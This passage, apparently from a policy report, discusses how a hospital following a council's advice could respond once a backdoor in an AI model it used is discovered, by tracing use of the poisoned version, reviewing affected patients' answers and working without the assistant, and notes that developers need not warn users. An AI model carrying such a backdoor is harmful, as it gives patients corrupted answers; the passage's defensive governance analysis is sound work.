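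Some of the existing rules would help once someone else had discovered the backdoor. A hospital that followed the council's advice would have kept each model version with its settings and prompts, so it could work out when it had used the poisoned one and which patients' answers to review. Its staff would also have practised working without the assistant. But no agreement requires the developer to warn the hospital, so staff would have to notice the public warning themselves.
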